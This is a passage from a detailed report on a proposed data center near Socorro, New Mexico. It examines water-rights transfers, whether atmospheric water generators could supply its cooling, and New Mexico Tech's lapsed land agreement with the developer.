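Cox's objection therefore depends on how much water the project needs. The early estimate of a million gallons a day comes to about 1,120 acre-feet a year, a little under half of the water right. That could well have exceeded what the farm was pumping. Oracle's later figure of 11 million gallons in total is about 34 acre-feet. If that figure holds, the change would probably reduce pumping, at least on the farm's land. But the developers would then have bought about 70 times as much water as they say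 they need. Unless the State Engineer limits the permit to the smaller amount, they could use more later or sell the rest.

Local farmers disagree about the risk. Edward Ogaz, who grows 500 acres of chile and heads the New Mexico Chile Association, told Michigan Public that he believed the developers' assurances and did not expect the project to affect its neighbors. Eddie Estrada, a weekend pecan grower six miles from the site, has lost many of his trees to the water shortage. He feared there would not be enough water left for residents or farmers.

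The state also wants to buy farm water in the same area. In May 2026, the US Supreme Court approved a settlement of Texas's long lawsuit over the river. The settlement requires New Mexico to buy out water users and retire 9,200 acres of irrigated farmland below Elephant Butte over the next decade. The first round of voluntary purchases begins in January 2027, according to *State gives more info on water rights purchases* (Raess, 2026). Lara Cadena, the state representative who criticized the speed of Doña Ana County's vote, objected that the state was working out how to retire farmland while letting data centers put large amounts of water to a new use. A data center that bought a farm's water right would help the state reach its target if it left most of the water unused, but if it used the full amount, the state would have to find its savings elsewhere, with fewer farms to buy from.

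### The earlier fight over the Plains of San Agustin

People in western Socorro County had already faced a large water request from an outside company. In 2007, Augustin Plains Ranch applied to pump 54,000 acre-feet a year from under the Plains of San Agustin, the high basin where the Very Large Array stands, and pipe it toward the Rio Grande. Hundreds of people protested. The State Engineer rejected the application in 2012 and a revised version in 2018, in large part because the company had not shown who would use the water and for what.

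It is hard to tell how much this shaped the reaction to Green Data. The drought and Project Jupiter were more recent and would explain much of the concern by themselves. But residents had learned from the earlier case that they could protest a water application and win. Residents are also interested in water policy beyond single projects. El Defensor Chieftain's *Conversations about water* describes a community meeting on draft state rules for regional water planning, where the presenter thought the discussion in Socorro was especially good.

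### What Green Data would have needed

If Bak's air-to-water system had fallen short, Green Data would have needed to buy or lease water rights, or find a supplier that already had enough. Using river rights to replace the water the data center consumed would have taken about 480 acres of valley farmland out of irrigation for every 1,000 acre-feet consumed per year.

A river right alone would not have been enough to run a data center through a summer like 2026, when the canals had water only for the Pueblos. The company would probably have needed wells, with river rights to offset their effect on the river. The site that Data Center Map gives, west of Socorro Peak, is also far from the valley's canals. Groundwater there generally moves east toward the city and the river, so the State Engineer would have had to consider the city's wells and springs and any ranch wells nearby.

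Another option would have been to buy water from the city of Socorro, but the city would have needed enough water rights of its own to cover the extra demand. Without them, the city would have had to go through the same process.

The State Engineer, not the county commission or the university's regents, would have decided whether to approve a transfer of water rights. The county, the conservancy district, or a farmer who expected to lose water could have filed a protest.

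## Cooling the data center with water taken from the air

Jason Bak proposed to avoid relying on the river and the aquifer by using atmospheric water generation (AWG), which produces liquid water from moisture in the air. At the May 19 town hall, he said AWG would supply the "vast majority" of the project's water, according to Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico land commissioner shoots down Canadian data center company's pitch*. Bowling also reported that Bak said at other public meetings that the method could give the parched region a surplus.

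After the town hall, Jackson, the university's president, said he was arranging to inspect Bak's generator and did not yet know whether it could work at the scale of a large data center. The April petition, *No Data Center in Socorro, NM behind M Mountain!*, asked for peer-reviewed papers and real-world tests in arid air.

Such papers exist, and together with climate records they allow a rough test of the claim. The result depends mostly on how the data center would have cooled its servers, and no cooling design for Socorro seems to be public. If it had evaporated water, as many data centers do, AWG could not have supplied enough without an unreasonable amount of machinery and electricity. With a closed loop and dry coolers, the site would have needed so little water that AWG might well have supplied most of it.

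### How data centers get rid of heat

A data center's cooling system carries heat from the chips to the edge of the building, in air or liquid, and then releases it outdoors. Water use depends almost entirely on how the system releases the heat.

In evaporative cooling, warm water flows through a tower where some of it evaporates, carrying away heat. STACK Infrastructure's *Project Jupiter Minimal Water Usage* (2025) compares this to sweating. The salts stay behind, so the operator also has to drain some of the water, called blowdown, before it gets too salty. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, so a data center that removed all its heat this way would evaporate nearly 1.5 liters for each kWh its computers used. Blowdown would raise the total to about 1.8 liters.

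A closed loop circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes, but the liquid has to release its heat somewhere. Some closed loops transfer it to a cooling tower, which evaporates water. A closed-loop system therefore uses little water only if its outdoor equipment removes heat without evaporating water.

Dry coolers work like a car radiator, with fans that blow outside air past finned tubes of liquid. They evaporate no water, but they cannot make the liquid colder than the outside air. On hot days an operator may need chillers, which are refrigeration machines that use much more electricity than fans. Socorro's climate is fairly good for dry cooling. Its average daily high is about 92°F in June and July and 52°F in January, according to the federal climate data in *Socorro, New Mexico*. Some of the newest AI servers can be cooled with liquid as warm as 113°F, so a tenant with such servers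 might rarely need chillers.

The extra electricity is usually measured by power usage effectiveness, a site's total electricity divided by what its computers use. Efficient data centers that evaporate water often report about 1.1. Edged Energy, which builds data centers with waterless cooling, claimed an average of 1.15 for its portfolio in an announcement that TechPowerUp carried. On those figures, a 2 GW site would need about 100 megawatts more without evaporation. In a New Mexico summer, the extra demand could be two or three times that if the servers needed cooler liquid. Most of it would come in the months when a solar array produces the most.

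Operators often choose evaporative cooling anyway. The University of Texas at Austin's *Water Requirements for DC White Paper* attributes this partly to economic incentives that favor performance and low cost over protecting water supplies.

### How much water 2 gigawatts would need

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters of water a data center uses on site for each kilowatt-hour of electricity its computers use. A lower number is better. At full power all year, 2 GW of computers would use 17.5 billion kWh, so each liter per kilowatt-hour would add up to 17.5 billion liters a year, or about 4.6 billion gallons (14,200 acre-feet).

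*Thirsty Data*, Cook and Kinney's August 2026 presentation for New Mexico legislators, gives an average of about 95 gallons of water per megawatt-hour, a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, Green Data would have used 1.7 billion gallons, or 5,100 acre-feet, a year. By the same method, all the data centers now operating in New Mexico use about 152 million gallons a year for cooling. Socorro County businesses with their own water supply pumped 1,274 acre-feet in 2000.

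Companies that sell AWG equipment sometimes use a higher average. Han Park, a product specialist at the AWG company Atoco, puts it at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, which would mean 25,600 acre-feet a year for 2 GW, close to what full-time evaporation would take. The lower average is more plausible for the industry as a whole because many sites evaporate water for only part of the year or not at all.

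A closed loop with dry coolers reduces water use to almost nothing. Oracle (2026) said in June that the cooling loop at the 2.5 GW Project Jupiter needs a single fill of about 2.5 million gallons. At the same ratio, a 2 GW site would need about 2 million gallons, or 6 acre-feet. Oracle says the loop needs no replenishment, but also mentions a "low volume of ongoing water" for maintenance. If maintenance took a tenth of the fill each year, the 2 GW site would use 200,000 gallons annually.

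The people in the buildings would use far more water than the allowance for the loop. In April, Oracle (2026) estimated that Project Jupiter would need about 20,000 gallons a day for kitchens, restrooms and other office uses, with a promised maximum of 60,000. The lower figure is 7.3 million gallons a year. With the allowance for the loop, the total is 7.5 million gallons, or 23 acre-feet, which is less than half a percent of what the same data center would use at the average WUE.

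These are a developer's forecasts for a site still under construction, but STACK, one of Project Jupiter's developers, says several of its data centers have run similar systems for years, including one in Hillsboro, Oregon, that opened in 2022. The drop in Project Jupiter's water estimates came more from changes to its power supply than from its cooling, since Oracle replaced water-intensive gas turbines with fuel cells, according to Fortune (2026). Solar panels need little water beyond occasional washing, so Green Data would have avoided most of the water use associated with generating power unless it added a thermal power plant or reactors.

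### How a machine gets water out of the air

Most commercial machines that take water from the air work by condensation. A fan pulls air across a coil that a refrigerator keeps below the air's dew point, the temperature at which its moisture starts to condense. Water drips off the coil into a tank, and filters and ultraviolet light make it safe to drink. The machine runs on electricity and releases drier air and waste heat.

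This is a dehumidifier with a water filter, and Gayoso, Moylan and colleagues (2024), in *Techno-Economic Analysis of Atmospheric Water Harvesting Across Climates*, modeled exactly that. They chose a commercial dehumidifier that draws 0.95 kilowatts whatever the weather. Its manufacturer gives three output figures:

- 111 liters a day at 90°F and 90 percent relative humidity, or 0.2 kWh per liter
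- 61.5 liters a day at 80°F and 60 percent, or 0.37 kWh per liter
- 8 liters a day at 80°F and 20 percent, or nearly 2.9 kWh per liter

The machine's output falls by 87 percent between the second and third conditions, although the moisture in the air falls by only two-thirds. In dry air the coil has to be much colder before anything condenses, and more of the refrigeration goes into chilling the air. If the dew point is below freezing, the moisture turns to frost on the coil. Gayoso and colleagues count the output in those hours as zero. A machine could melt the frost and start again, but this would use more energy.

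Sorbent machines use a material that captures and holds water vapor, such as a salt, a gel or a metal-organic framework (a crystal full of tiny pores). Once the material has taken up enough, heat drives the vapor off into a closed chamber. The air there becomes so humid that the water condenses without deep refrigeration, which lets sorbent machines work in much drier air. *Adsorption-based atmospheric water harvesting device for arid climates* (Kim, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes condensation as impractical below about 40 percent relative humidity and presents a sorbent device as the alternative. However, releasing a liter of water from a sorbent takes at least as much heat as evaporating a liter, and usually more. The heat can come from sunlight or other equipment, so it need not all come from electricity.

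### How much moisture Socorro's air holds

At 80°F and 60 percent humidity, a cubic meter of air contains about 15 grams of water vapor. Manufacturers commonly test their machines under these conditions, which match a muggy summer day in the eastern United States.

The nearest city with a full humidity record is Albuquerque, about 75 miles north of Socorro and several hundred feet higher. The table combines Albuquerque's average dew points, from *2001 Albuquerque, New Mexico (ABQ)*, with Socorro's average temperatures, and the moisture figures are calculated from both.

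| Month | Average dew point, Albuquerque (°F) | Average low and high, Socorro (°F) | Moisture (grams per cubic meter) | Share of moisture at 80°F and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5 | 22–52 | 2.9 | 19% |
| February | 21.1 | 27–60 | 3.0 | 20% |
| March | 21.4 | 34–69 | 3.0 | 20% |
| April | 23.6 | 41–76 | 3.3 | 21% |
| May | 30.7 | 48–82 | 4.3 | 28% |
| June | 38.5 | 58–92 | 5.8 | 38% |
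| July | 48.8 | 65–92 | 8.5 | 56% |
| August | 51.9 | 62–90 | 9.6 | 63% |
| September | 43.4 | 54–84 | 7.1 | 46% |
| October | 33.0 | 41–73 | 4.8 | 32% |
| November | 24.3 | 31–61 | 3.4 | 23% |
| December | 20.0 | 24–52 | 2.9 | 19% |

Socorro may be slightly more humid than Albuquerque because it is at a lower elevation, but the difference is probably small. On the afternoon of December 28, 2025, NOAA (2025) recorded a dew point of 18.5°F at Socorro's airport, close to Albuquerque's December average. This is only one reading, but it gives no reason to expect a much wetter climate.

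Over the year, the air holds about a third as much moisture as in the test conditions. Relative humidity can be misleading here because cold air contains very little water even at January's average of about 50 percent.

A condensation machine would lose even more output than the last column suggests. Air cooled to just above freezing still holds about 5 grams of water for each cubic meter drawn in. In August that leaves roughly 4.5 grams to collect, compared with 10 in the test conditions, and in June it leaves less than 1 gram. From November through May the average dew point is below freezing, and only a few days are damp enough to yield water.

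Gayoso and colleagues found the same pattern when they modeled a machine in Phoenix. The machine produced 397 liters in June, when the average dew point was about the same as Albuquerque's, and 1,470 liters in July, when Phoenix was more humid than Albuquerque is in any month. It made 37 liters in the worst winter month and could run for only 55 percent of the hours in the year. The June figure may be too high because the researchers had no manufacturer's data for conditions between humid and very dry and assumed the machine worked as efficiently in June as it does at 60 percent humidity.

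The best season for taking water from the air in Socorro is short and irregular. According to the National Weather Service's *Albuquerque Dew Point Tracker Statistics & Archive*, monsoon moisture reaches the central Rio Grande valley around July 9 on average. It then comes in bursts with drier breaks between, and some years are much wetter than others.

### The WaterCube and Green Data's unnamed supplier

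One large commercial machine has come up in the local debate, the WaterCube WC-1000 from Genesis Systems. The company's *WC 1000 WaterCube® 1000 Spec Sheet* (2024) lists an output of at least 1,000 gallons a day at 80°F and 60 percent humidity. The machine is about the size of a shipping container, draws 52 kilowatts and operates between 40°F and 110°F. Average nighttime lows in Socorro are below 40°F from November through March.

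Genesis Systems' current product page, *WaterCube 1000*, lists an efficiency of 1 kWh per gallon, or 0.26 kWh per liter. The other specifications imply a higher figure, since drawing 52 kilowatts for 24 hours to make 1,000 gallons uses 1.25 kWh per gallon, or 0.33 kWh per liter. Output above 1,000 gallons or a power draw usually below the maximum could explain the difference.

No public evidence shows that Green Data meant to use the WC-1000. The name comes from a reader's comment under Sierra County Citizen's *Proposal for new data center back on the drawing board*, an article about the company's later and much smaller plan at Spaceport America. The article names no model. It describes Green Data's partner as an Australian company that wants to open a factory in Santa Teresa, but Genesis Systems is based in Tampa, Florida, according to its *Driven by Innovation*. The WC-1000 is still a useful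 example of what a buyer can order now.

At the Spaceport meeting, someone on Green Data's side said a single unit could produce 125,000 gallons a year. To make that much, the WC-1000 would have to run at its full rating of 1,000 gallons a day for 125 days, or about the whole monsoon season, in air nearly twice as moist as Socorro's. A machine with that rating, running in Socorro from June through October, would make about 70,000 gallons a year if its output fell only in proportion to the moisture. That estimate is probably high, because output usually falls faster than moisture.

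### How many machines, and how much electricity

The two tests here are original calculations, not Green Data's. The first estimates how many machines the data center would need by dividing its yearly water use by one machine's yearly output, using either the WC-1000's full rating every day or the estimated 70,000 gallons in Socorro. The second multiplies the WUE by the electricity a machine needs per liter, which gives the electricity for making water as a share of what the computers use.

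The table's electricity figures are 0.33 kWh per liter of water at the maker's rating and 0.7 in Socorro. A WC-1000 would average the higher figure if it drew 52 kilowatts from June through October to make 70,000 gallons. Gayoso and colleagues' Phoenix results also imply about 0.7.

| Cooling design | WUE | Water per year (acre-feet) | Machines at maker's rating | Machines in Socorro | Electricity at maker's rating | Electricity in Socorro |
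|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time evaporation | 1.8 | 25,600 | 22,800 | 119,000 | 59% | 126% |
| One liter per kWh | 1.0 | 14,200 | 12,700 | 66,000 | 33% | 70% |
| Average data center | 0.36 | 5,100 | 4,600 | 24,000 | 12% | 25% |
| Closed loop, dry coolers and offices | 0.002 | 23 | 21 | 107 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

If the data center used evaporative cooling full-time, making the water would take more electricity than running the computers. Even at the average WUE, the site would need about 24,000 machines the size of shipping containers, which would draw more than 1.2 GW from June through October. Averaged over the year, that is about half a gigawatt, as much as a conventional solar farm covering all 10,000 acres would produce. The operator would also have to store up to a billion gallons of water for the months when the machines were idle.

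The volume of air is a problem too. To collect 4.6 million gallons on an average August day, machines that caught 30 percent of the moisture would have to process about six cubic kilometers of air, enough to cover the whole site nearly 500 feet deep. Thousands of machines close together would dry the air for those downwind unless the wind replaced it quickly. Researchers are still studying the local effects of large-scale extraction, according to *A field comes of age*, the Arizona Water Innovation Initiative's account of a January 2026 conference on the technology.

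The water would also be expensive. Gayoso and colleagues estimate that water from their small machine would cost $0.17 per liter in an arid climate with grid power, or about $210,000 per acre-foot. For a user who already owned solar panels, the cost would fall to $0.09 per liter. Larger machines may be cheaper, but at $0.09 the average data center in the table would still spend more than $550 million a year on water. Gayoso and colleagues write that the technology is not meant to compete with wells and suggest it for emergencies and places without other supplies.

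Latitude Media reports a sorbent company's claim that its process for taking water from the air uses less than 0.16 kWh per liter, compared with 0.4 to 1.3 for ordinary air conditioning equipment. If that held in Socorro's air, supplying a data center with average water use would take electricity equal to about 6 percent of what its computers use. An operator might accept that, but the same electricity would have a better use.

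### Why evaporating harvested water makes little sense

Condensing a liter of water from the air releases 0.68 kWh of heat, the same amount that evaporating it absorbs. The condensing machine has to expel that heat outdoors, along with the heat from its own motors. A site that condenses water and then evaporates it to cool servers therefore has to remove as much heat to make the water as the water later removes from the servers.

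Using refrigeration to cool the servers directly would be simpler than using it to make water. A good chiller can move four to six units of heat for each unit of electricity, so removing 0.68 kWh of server heat takes 0.11 to 0.17 kWh. Making the liter of water needed to remove the same heat takes 0.33 kWh at the manufacturer's rating and about 0.7 kWh in Socorro. Direct chilling would use between a sixth and a half as much electricity, and it needs no new water. Dry coolers without chillers use even less electricity.

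One reasonable objection to this argument is that water is easy to store, so an operator could make it when solar power is abundant and evaporate it on a hot afternoon when power is short. But the array would run short of power in winter, when the servers need the least help with cooling and the air holds the least water.

The second objection is that sorbent machines can run on waste heat, and a data center produces plenty of it. Bryan Barton, chief technology officer of the AWG company AirJoule, said at the Arizona conference that using waste heat from industrial sites could significantly improve efficiency and costs. It would reduce the need for electricity, and Atoco and others hope to sell such systems to data centers. But the heat leaves the sorbent with the vapor and comes out again when the vapor condenses, so the site would need dry equipment to release it to the air. A developer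 with that equipment could connect the servers to it and avoid evaporating water. Using waste heat to produce cheap drinking water makes more sense than using it to supply a cooling tower.

### Where the idea could work

The case for atmospheric water generation (AWG) is much stronger if the data center uses a closed loop and dry coolers. It would then need an estimated 107 machines to supply 23 acre-feet a year, a manageable purchase for a project that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nearly all of that water would go to office needs. Topping up the loop alone would take three machines, and about 30 could produce the water for the first fill in a single season.

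The machines would not need to run in winter, as someone at the Spaceport meeting pointed out when asked about the dry climate. A 2 GW data center with this design could collect its water from June to October and store about 4 million gallons in tanks for the rest of the year. The array would have its largest surplus of power in summer and early fall, at least on days without monsoon clouds overhead.

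Companies already sell AWG for needs fairly similar to those of a remote data center's kitchens and restrooms. In June 2026, WaHa, a Colorado company, named a distributor for workforce camps in the oil fields of West Texas and New Mexico, where trucks often bring the water for drinking, cooking and washing (WaHa, 2026).

Bak's claim about the "vast majority" could therefore have been true, but it would have been much less important than it sounded. A closed loop with dry coolers would have saved about 5,100 acre-feet a year compared with an average data center, and AWG would then have replaced the last 23. Green Data could instead have covered those 23 acre-feet by acquiring the water rights of about 11 acres of valley farmland.

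The case for the promised surplus looks weaker. A thousand extra machines in Socorro would make about 215 acre-feet of water a year, equal to the transferable water from about 100 acres of farmland, and would draw 52 megawatts from June through October. Few farmers or towns could afford this water without a large subsidy. It is also unclear how water taken from the air fits into existing water rights, which speakers at the Arizona conference discussed as an open question.

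In a written statement included in *Rep. Vasquez calls for New Mexico county to approve data center moratorium* (Bowling, 2026), Bak made the more defensible claim that the design was "minimizing reliance" on the region's land, grid and water resources. A closed loop with dry coolers could minimize reliance on the region's water without any AWG.

### Results from dry climates

Researchers have collected water from desert air, which answers part of the petition's question. *From atmospheric water to practical water access* describes a portable, solar-powered device, reported in *Nature Water*, that uses cotton fabric coated with a moisture-absorbing gel. It collected 4.7 liters a day per square meter in Austin, Texas, and 4.3 in the much drier Chihuahuan Desert, which extends into southern New Mexico. At first the desert device dried out early in the day and its output fell. The researchers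 recovered most of the loss by running three batches a day instead of two.

That is encouraging because it shows that dry air does not always reduce output sharply. At 4.3 liters, a data center with average water use would need about 1,000 acres of these devices, while the closed-loop design would need less than 5 acres.

Devices in other field tests used more energy per liter. *Environmentally adaptive MOF-based device enables continuous self-optimizing atmospheric water harvesting* describes a device with 400 grams of a metal-organic framework that ran for more than a month in Amman, Jordan. It produced 52 milliliters per cycle during the day, at about 17 percent humidity, and 105 milliliters per cycle at night, using 1.67 to 5.25 kWh per liter. The portable device in *Exceptional water production yield enabled by batch-processed portable water harvester* produced 0.31 liters in a day when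 humidity fell to about 15 percent, using roughly 2.2 kWh per liter. Both devices used several times as much energy per liter as a condensation machine needs in humid air, but they worked in air where such a machine would produce little or no water.

Laboratories are finding ways to reduce the energy needed to collect water from air. *High-efficiency atmospheric water harvesting enabled by ultrasonic extraction* (2025) reports that shaking water out of a sorbent with ultrasound took no more than a fifth of the energy of heating it out. The materials' lifespan is less clear. *Hydrogels for Climate Change Mitigation*, a review of water-absorbing gels, notes that tests so far have run for weeks or months, while a practical water supply needs materials that work for years.

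Commercial equipment for harvesting water from dry air is also at an early stage. At the end of 2025, Atoco was still planning field tests of its container-sized prototypes and hoped to begin sales in late 2026, according to AIChE's *Atmospheric Water Harvesting* (2025). In July 2026, the Australian government awarded about 1.9 million Australian dollars for a trial on a single farm, according to the University of Newcastle's *Hydro Harvester secures $1.9 million for WA farm trial* (2026). Neither project is close to producing the millions of gallons a day that a data center with evaporative cooling would need.

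### A trial that could settle the claim

Jackson would not have learned much from looking at Bak's generator, as he planned to do, because any working dehumidifier makes some water on a damp day. A useful trial would run the proposed machine in Socorro for a full year, including the dry weeks of June and the freezing nights of winter. Someone independent of Green Data would measure the water produced and all the electricity used, including for fans, defrosting and water treatment, and publish the daily results with the temperature and dew point.

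Arizona State University is already independently evaluating machines in desert conditions, and its *Arizona Atmospheric Water Harvesting (AzAWH) Testbeds* could serve as a model. Closer to Socorro, Anjali Mulchandani, a coauthor of the Phoenix estimates, teaches at the University of New Mexico. New Mexico Tech could have hosted the machine for a small fraction of the project's cost.

The trial would need a clear standard for success. If one machine made 125,000 gallons in a year, it would confirm the company's figure. About 70,000 gallons, at 0.7 kWh per liter, would match the estimate here and still be enough for a closed loop. Testing a row of machines would show how much they dried one another's air, which would matter at a site with hundreds of them.

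Green Data would first have had to publish a cooling design and a yearly water budget. An average data center uses more than 200 times as much water as one with a closed loop and dry coolers, a far larger difference than any plausible one between atmospheric water generators. A binding limit on water use would also have protected residents more than a successful trial, because a tenant could later install evaporative cooling to save electricity.

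## New Mexico Tech's land and the agreement it let lapse

Green Data needed thousands of acres for its private project, and New Mexico Tech, a public university, had land near Socorro and wanted new income, so the two made an agreement. It lasted about five months, and the first reason Jackson gave for ending it was that the university did not have enough land.

### Why the university was interested

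Jackson's reasons for his interest were mainly financial. At the May 19 town hall, he said the legislature was telling state universities to become more "self-sufficient" and "entrepreneurial", Paterson reports. He cited a study that found New Mexico Tech underfunded by $7 million, and said lawmakers had not closed the gap. He thought the university should consider Green Data as one possible source of revenue.

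New Mexico Tech's student government projected a budget of about $187,000 because of declining enrollment, according to the university's March 6 minutes. Regent Jerry Armijo said recent indicators were improving but warned that a falling number of high school graduates would be a long-term problem.

The university's income would probably have come from rent, since its May slides mention a "potential land-lease agreement". Nobody seems to have published a proposed rent, but a rough estimate is possible. If the $7 million gap is annual and the university had leased out 5,000 acres, closing the gap would have taken $1,400 an acre each year. U.S. solar developers commonly pay a few hundred to two thousand dollars an acre, usually toward the low end for dry rangeland. At $500 an acre, the rent would have been $2.5 million. To close the gap, the university would have needed a much higher rent for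 the land under the data center itself, or a share of the revenue.

Jackson had said publicly that he was "somewhat indifferent" about whether the project went ahead, according to Bowling.

### From an introduction to a letter of intent

Bak's contact with the university began in 2024, through Spaceport America. Jackson became interim president in July 2025, after Mahyar Amouzegar resigned, according to El Defensor Chieftain's *Five finalists approved by NMT board of regents*. Less than two weeks before he resigned, the regents had restricted Amouzegar's authority to hire. Jackson was still interim president when the university signed the letter of intent. The regents gave him the permanent job on April 17, effective May 1.

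Press reports give the month of the letter but not its terms. Letters of intent usually leave both sides free to abandon the deal, but they often include binding promises, such as keeping the talks confidential or not negotiating with anyone else for a set time. A confidentiality clause would help explain why the public heard nothing for two months, and an exclusivity clause would have kept the university from seeking other offers. Jackson's June statement suggests only that the letter had an end date, because he wrote that the parties had agreed not to "renew or extend" it.

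### The regents' vote in March

New Mexico Tech's agenda for March 6, *Board of Regents Regular Meeting* (2026), lists a "Green Data Center Presentation" as an information-only item among the president's updates. According to the minutes, the regents discussed the need for due diligence, including on infrastructure and water use.

The regents then met in private for about an hour. The agenda listed legal and personnel matters for this session, but the motion to close the meeting added negotiations over "real property or water rights". The minutes do not identify the property. It could have been land for Green Data, but the university was also arranging to lease and eventually buy the Mountain Springs apartment complex. When the public session resumed, the chair, David Lepre, certified that the board had discussed only legal or personnel matters.

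Near the end of the meeting, Lepre asked administrators to keep evaluating Green Data's proposal and report back. The regents then unanimously approved a motion "giving authority to NMT administration regarding the Green Data Center". The minutes do not include the purpose of that authority. Given Lepre's request, it was most likely permission to continue the evaluation, but the university had signed the letter two months earlier. New Mexico's Open Meetings Act generally allows a public body to act only on items listed on its agenda. It is debatable whether listing a presentation gave the public enough notice of a vote.

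The university had been more open about its swimming pool, which was about to close. Administrators met with users and held a public town hall before asking the regents, at the same March 6 meeting, for authority to negotiate with the city over a shared pool. The university held its town hall on the data center four months after signing the agreement.

On April 17, Lepre told a crowded meeting that the board was at an early stage of gathering information and had made no decisions, according to New Mexico Tech's minutes. The regents had not approved a lease or a site, but they had voted in March to let the administration carry on.

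### The review the university planned

The May 19 slides from New Mexico Tech divide the review into phases, and the university could have stopped after any of the early ones:

1. In the exploratory phase, staff would collect general information about the project's size and scope and identify the main questions.
2. In later phases, they would seek more detail, have experts verify it, and work out which approvals the project needed and what a land lease might contain.
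3. In a final feasibility phase, the university would gather opinions from the campus, the local area and the state, publish its documents and prepare a recommendation.
4. If the project still looked viable, the university would draft an agreement with safeguards, such as performance requirements, and submit it for local, state and federal review. It would present its recommendation in public.
5. Green Data would build in stages and show that it was complying with the agreement before starting each new one. Reviews would continue once the data center was running.

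Any lease would have needed state review as well as the regents' approval. The slides do not name the state bodies involved, and the university still planned to ask state offices what it could agree to. For comparison, the Mountain Springs deal needed approval from the State Board of Finance and was still on the regents' agenda in July, four months after they approved paperwork for it. The rules for leasing out university land may differ from those for acquiring an apartment complex, but a data center lease is unlikely to have been quicker.

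The current regents might never have voted on one. The university tentatively planned to give the campus its first findings in the week of September 21, after the regents' September 11 meeting. The regents were next scheduled to meet on November 16, after the election for governor. According to the slides, a new governor might appoint new regents in early 2027.

The plan was sensible in outline, but its examples of "outside experts" included New Mexico Tech's own faculty and staff, who would not have been independent reviewers of a project that was supposed to bring the university money. Some of them would have been well qualified, though. The university is home to the state's geology bureau, and in April the regents approved purchases from five firms for the bureau's work on aquifers.

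### The alumni association's criticism

Before the town hall, the New Mexico Tech Alumni Association called on the regents to end negotiations with Green Data and its affiliates. In a statement quoted by Paterson, the association said a public institution had a responsibility to be open in its business dealings. It called the talks a "secret, sole source project process" that did not fit any public contracting procedure in New Mexico. Sole source means dealing with one company without inviting offers from others.

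The charge of secrecy is fair for January to early March. After that, the regents discussed the project in open session, but residents still had to rely on public records to learn about the letter of intent.

The complaint about a sole source is harder to judge. No rival bidder appears in the minutes or the press coverage, and none of the planned phases includes a call for other offers. But the state's Procurement Code deals with public spending on goods, services and construction, while a land lease would have brought money in. The university may therefore have had no legal duty under that code to seek bids. Seeking them would still have been wise, because competing offers would have shown what the land was worth, and the request might have attracted a company that had built a data center before.

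Jackson told critics that there was no contract and that the university had made no final decision. After the town hall, he told Bowling that Green Data might bring some benefit to the university, the city and the county, and that his duty was to investigate before saying no. His replies address the fear that he had already committed the university, but they do not explain why the public had to wait two months to hear about the letter or how much the university had checked before signing it.

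### The June 2 withdrawal

Two weeks after the town hall, Jackson announced the withdrawal in a campus letter that New Mexico Tech posted online. He wrote that both parties had concluded they should not continue "under the current framework."

His main reason was land. The university held less than half of the 16 square miles the project needed, and had no continuous block of "unencumbered" land that large. Land is encumbered when someone else has a claim on it, such as a lease or an easement, or when restrictions limit its use. Jackson did not say how much of the university's land was encumbered. Green Data could have tried to add neighboring property, but a deal with the university would not have secured the ranches and federal land in the area.

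Green Data could also have proposed a smaller project, but one that fit on the university's land would have been very different from the plan Bak had been promoting. An ordinary solar farm on 5,000 acres would generate, on average, only about an eighth of the power the planned data center would draw at full power.

The energy design was also unsettled. Besides the type of solar array, Jackson wanted to know whether the project could include other renewable sources, especially geothermal energy, which uses heat from underground. He had an academic interest in the idea, as the university offers a graduate certificate in geothermal energy and planned to ask the state to fund work on it. It also made practical sense because a geothermal plant can run day and night in every season, so it could have helped with the array's winter shortfall. Covering all of that shortfall, about half a gigawatt,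 would have taken a very large plant.

Jackson also wrote that the university's due diligence would take a long time and require an evaluation by "a neutral third party". This was stricter than the standard in the May slides, which would have let the university's own staff serve as the experts. He did not say who would carry out the evaluation or pay for it.

Jackson left room for new talks if the project's scope or the available land changed, or if a similar data center were already running. He did not specify how large that data center had to be or how long it had to operate, and he did not require Green Data to build it. The condition is reasonable for a university with no experience of such projects, but hard to meet for a developer whose main selling point is doing something new. Green Data's smaller plan at Spaceport America might eventually have provided an example, but in September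 the state land commissioner refused to approve it.

### Why the land shortage came up so late

Staff could have checked the university's property records before anyone signed the letter. The records would have shown, without a feasibility study, whether it owned 10,000 acres in one piece. Jackson wrote only that the problem emerged "during the initial phase of this process" and that an internal review had "confirmed" it. He did not say when the review began or why it had not happened before the signing.

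The letter may not have specified 10,000 acres, in which case the land shortage would have become clear only as the plan grew. Bak told Bowling that in Socorro he "saw the potential for something larger", but he did not say when he settled on the size. University leaders may have assumed they could add neighboring land later. Or they may have treated the letter as permission to start looking into the project and left even basic checks until afterward.

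The last explanation fits the May slides best. They list about a dozen subjects to investigate, including water, noise and broadband, but not land. By then Bak had been publicly describing a 10,000-acre project for about two months. Two weeks later, the lack of land was the first reason for ending the agreement.

That timing raises the question of whether land was the real reason. On May 19, Jackson was still planning a June town hall and said he was not ready to dismiss the project. He then faced hours of hostile comments, and he withdrew a week before the county's vote on a moratorium. His letter thanked people for their feedback and mentioned the concerns in Magdalena's resolution, but it did not give public opposition as a reason. The land shortage would have prevented the project as described, but it does not fully explain why the talks ended, since Jackson could have asked for a smaller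 plan and kept the letter in force. Opposition probably made that option less attractive, although no public document shows how much it influenced him.

### The regents since June

The regents' published agendas show no public vote on ending the agreement. The agenda for May 15, four days before the town hall, has no item on the data center (New Mexico Tech, *Board of Regents Regular Meeting*, 2026). Neither does the agenda for July 24, the first regular meeting after Jackson's announcement (New Mexico Tech, *Board of Regents Regular Meeting*, 2026). The July agenda does include discussions of the university's research park corporation, which works on commercializing research, and of the university's priorities for the 2027 legislative session.

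In early September, Bowling still said the university had backed out. The regents were scheduled to meet again on September 11 and November 16, but no news of a new letter of intent with Green Data had emerged by early December.

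## How residents organized and what they objected to

Val Thomas, a Socorro resident, started the main petition against Green Data's project on April 13, 2026, the month after Bak's talk to the electric cooperative. Seven weeks later the petition had more than 4,600 signatures, and the university was about to let its agreement with the company lapse.

### The petitions and the residents' group

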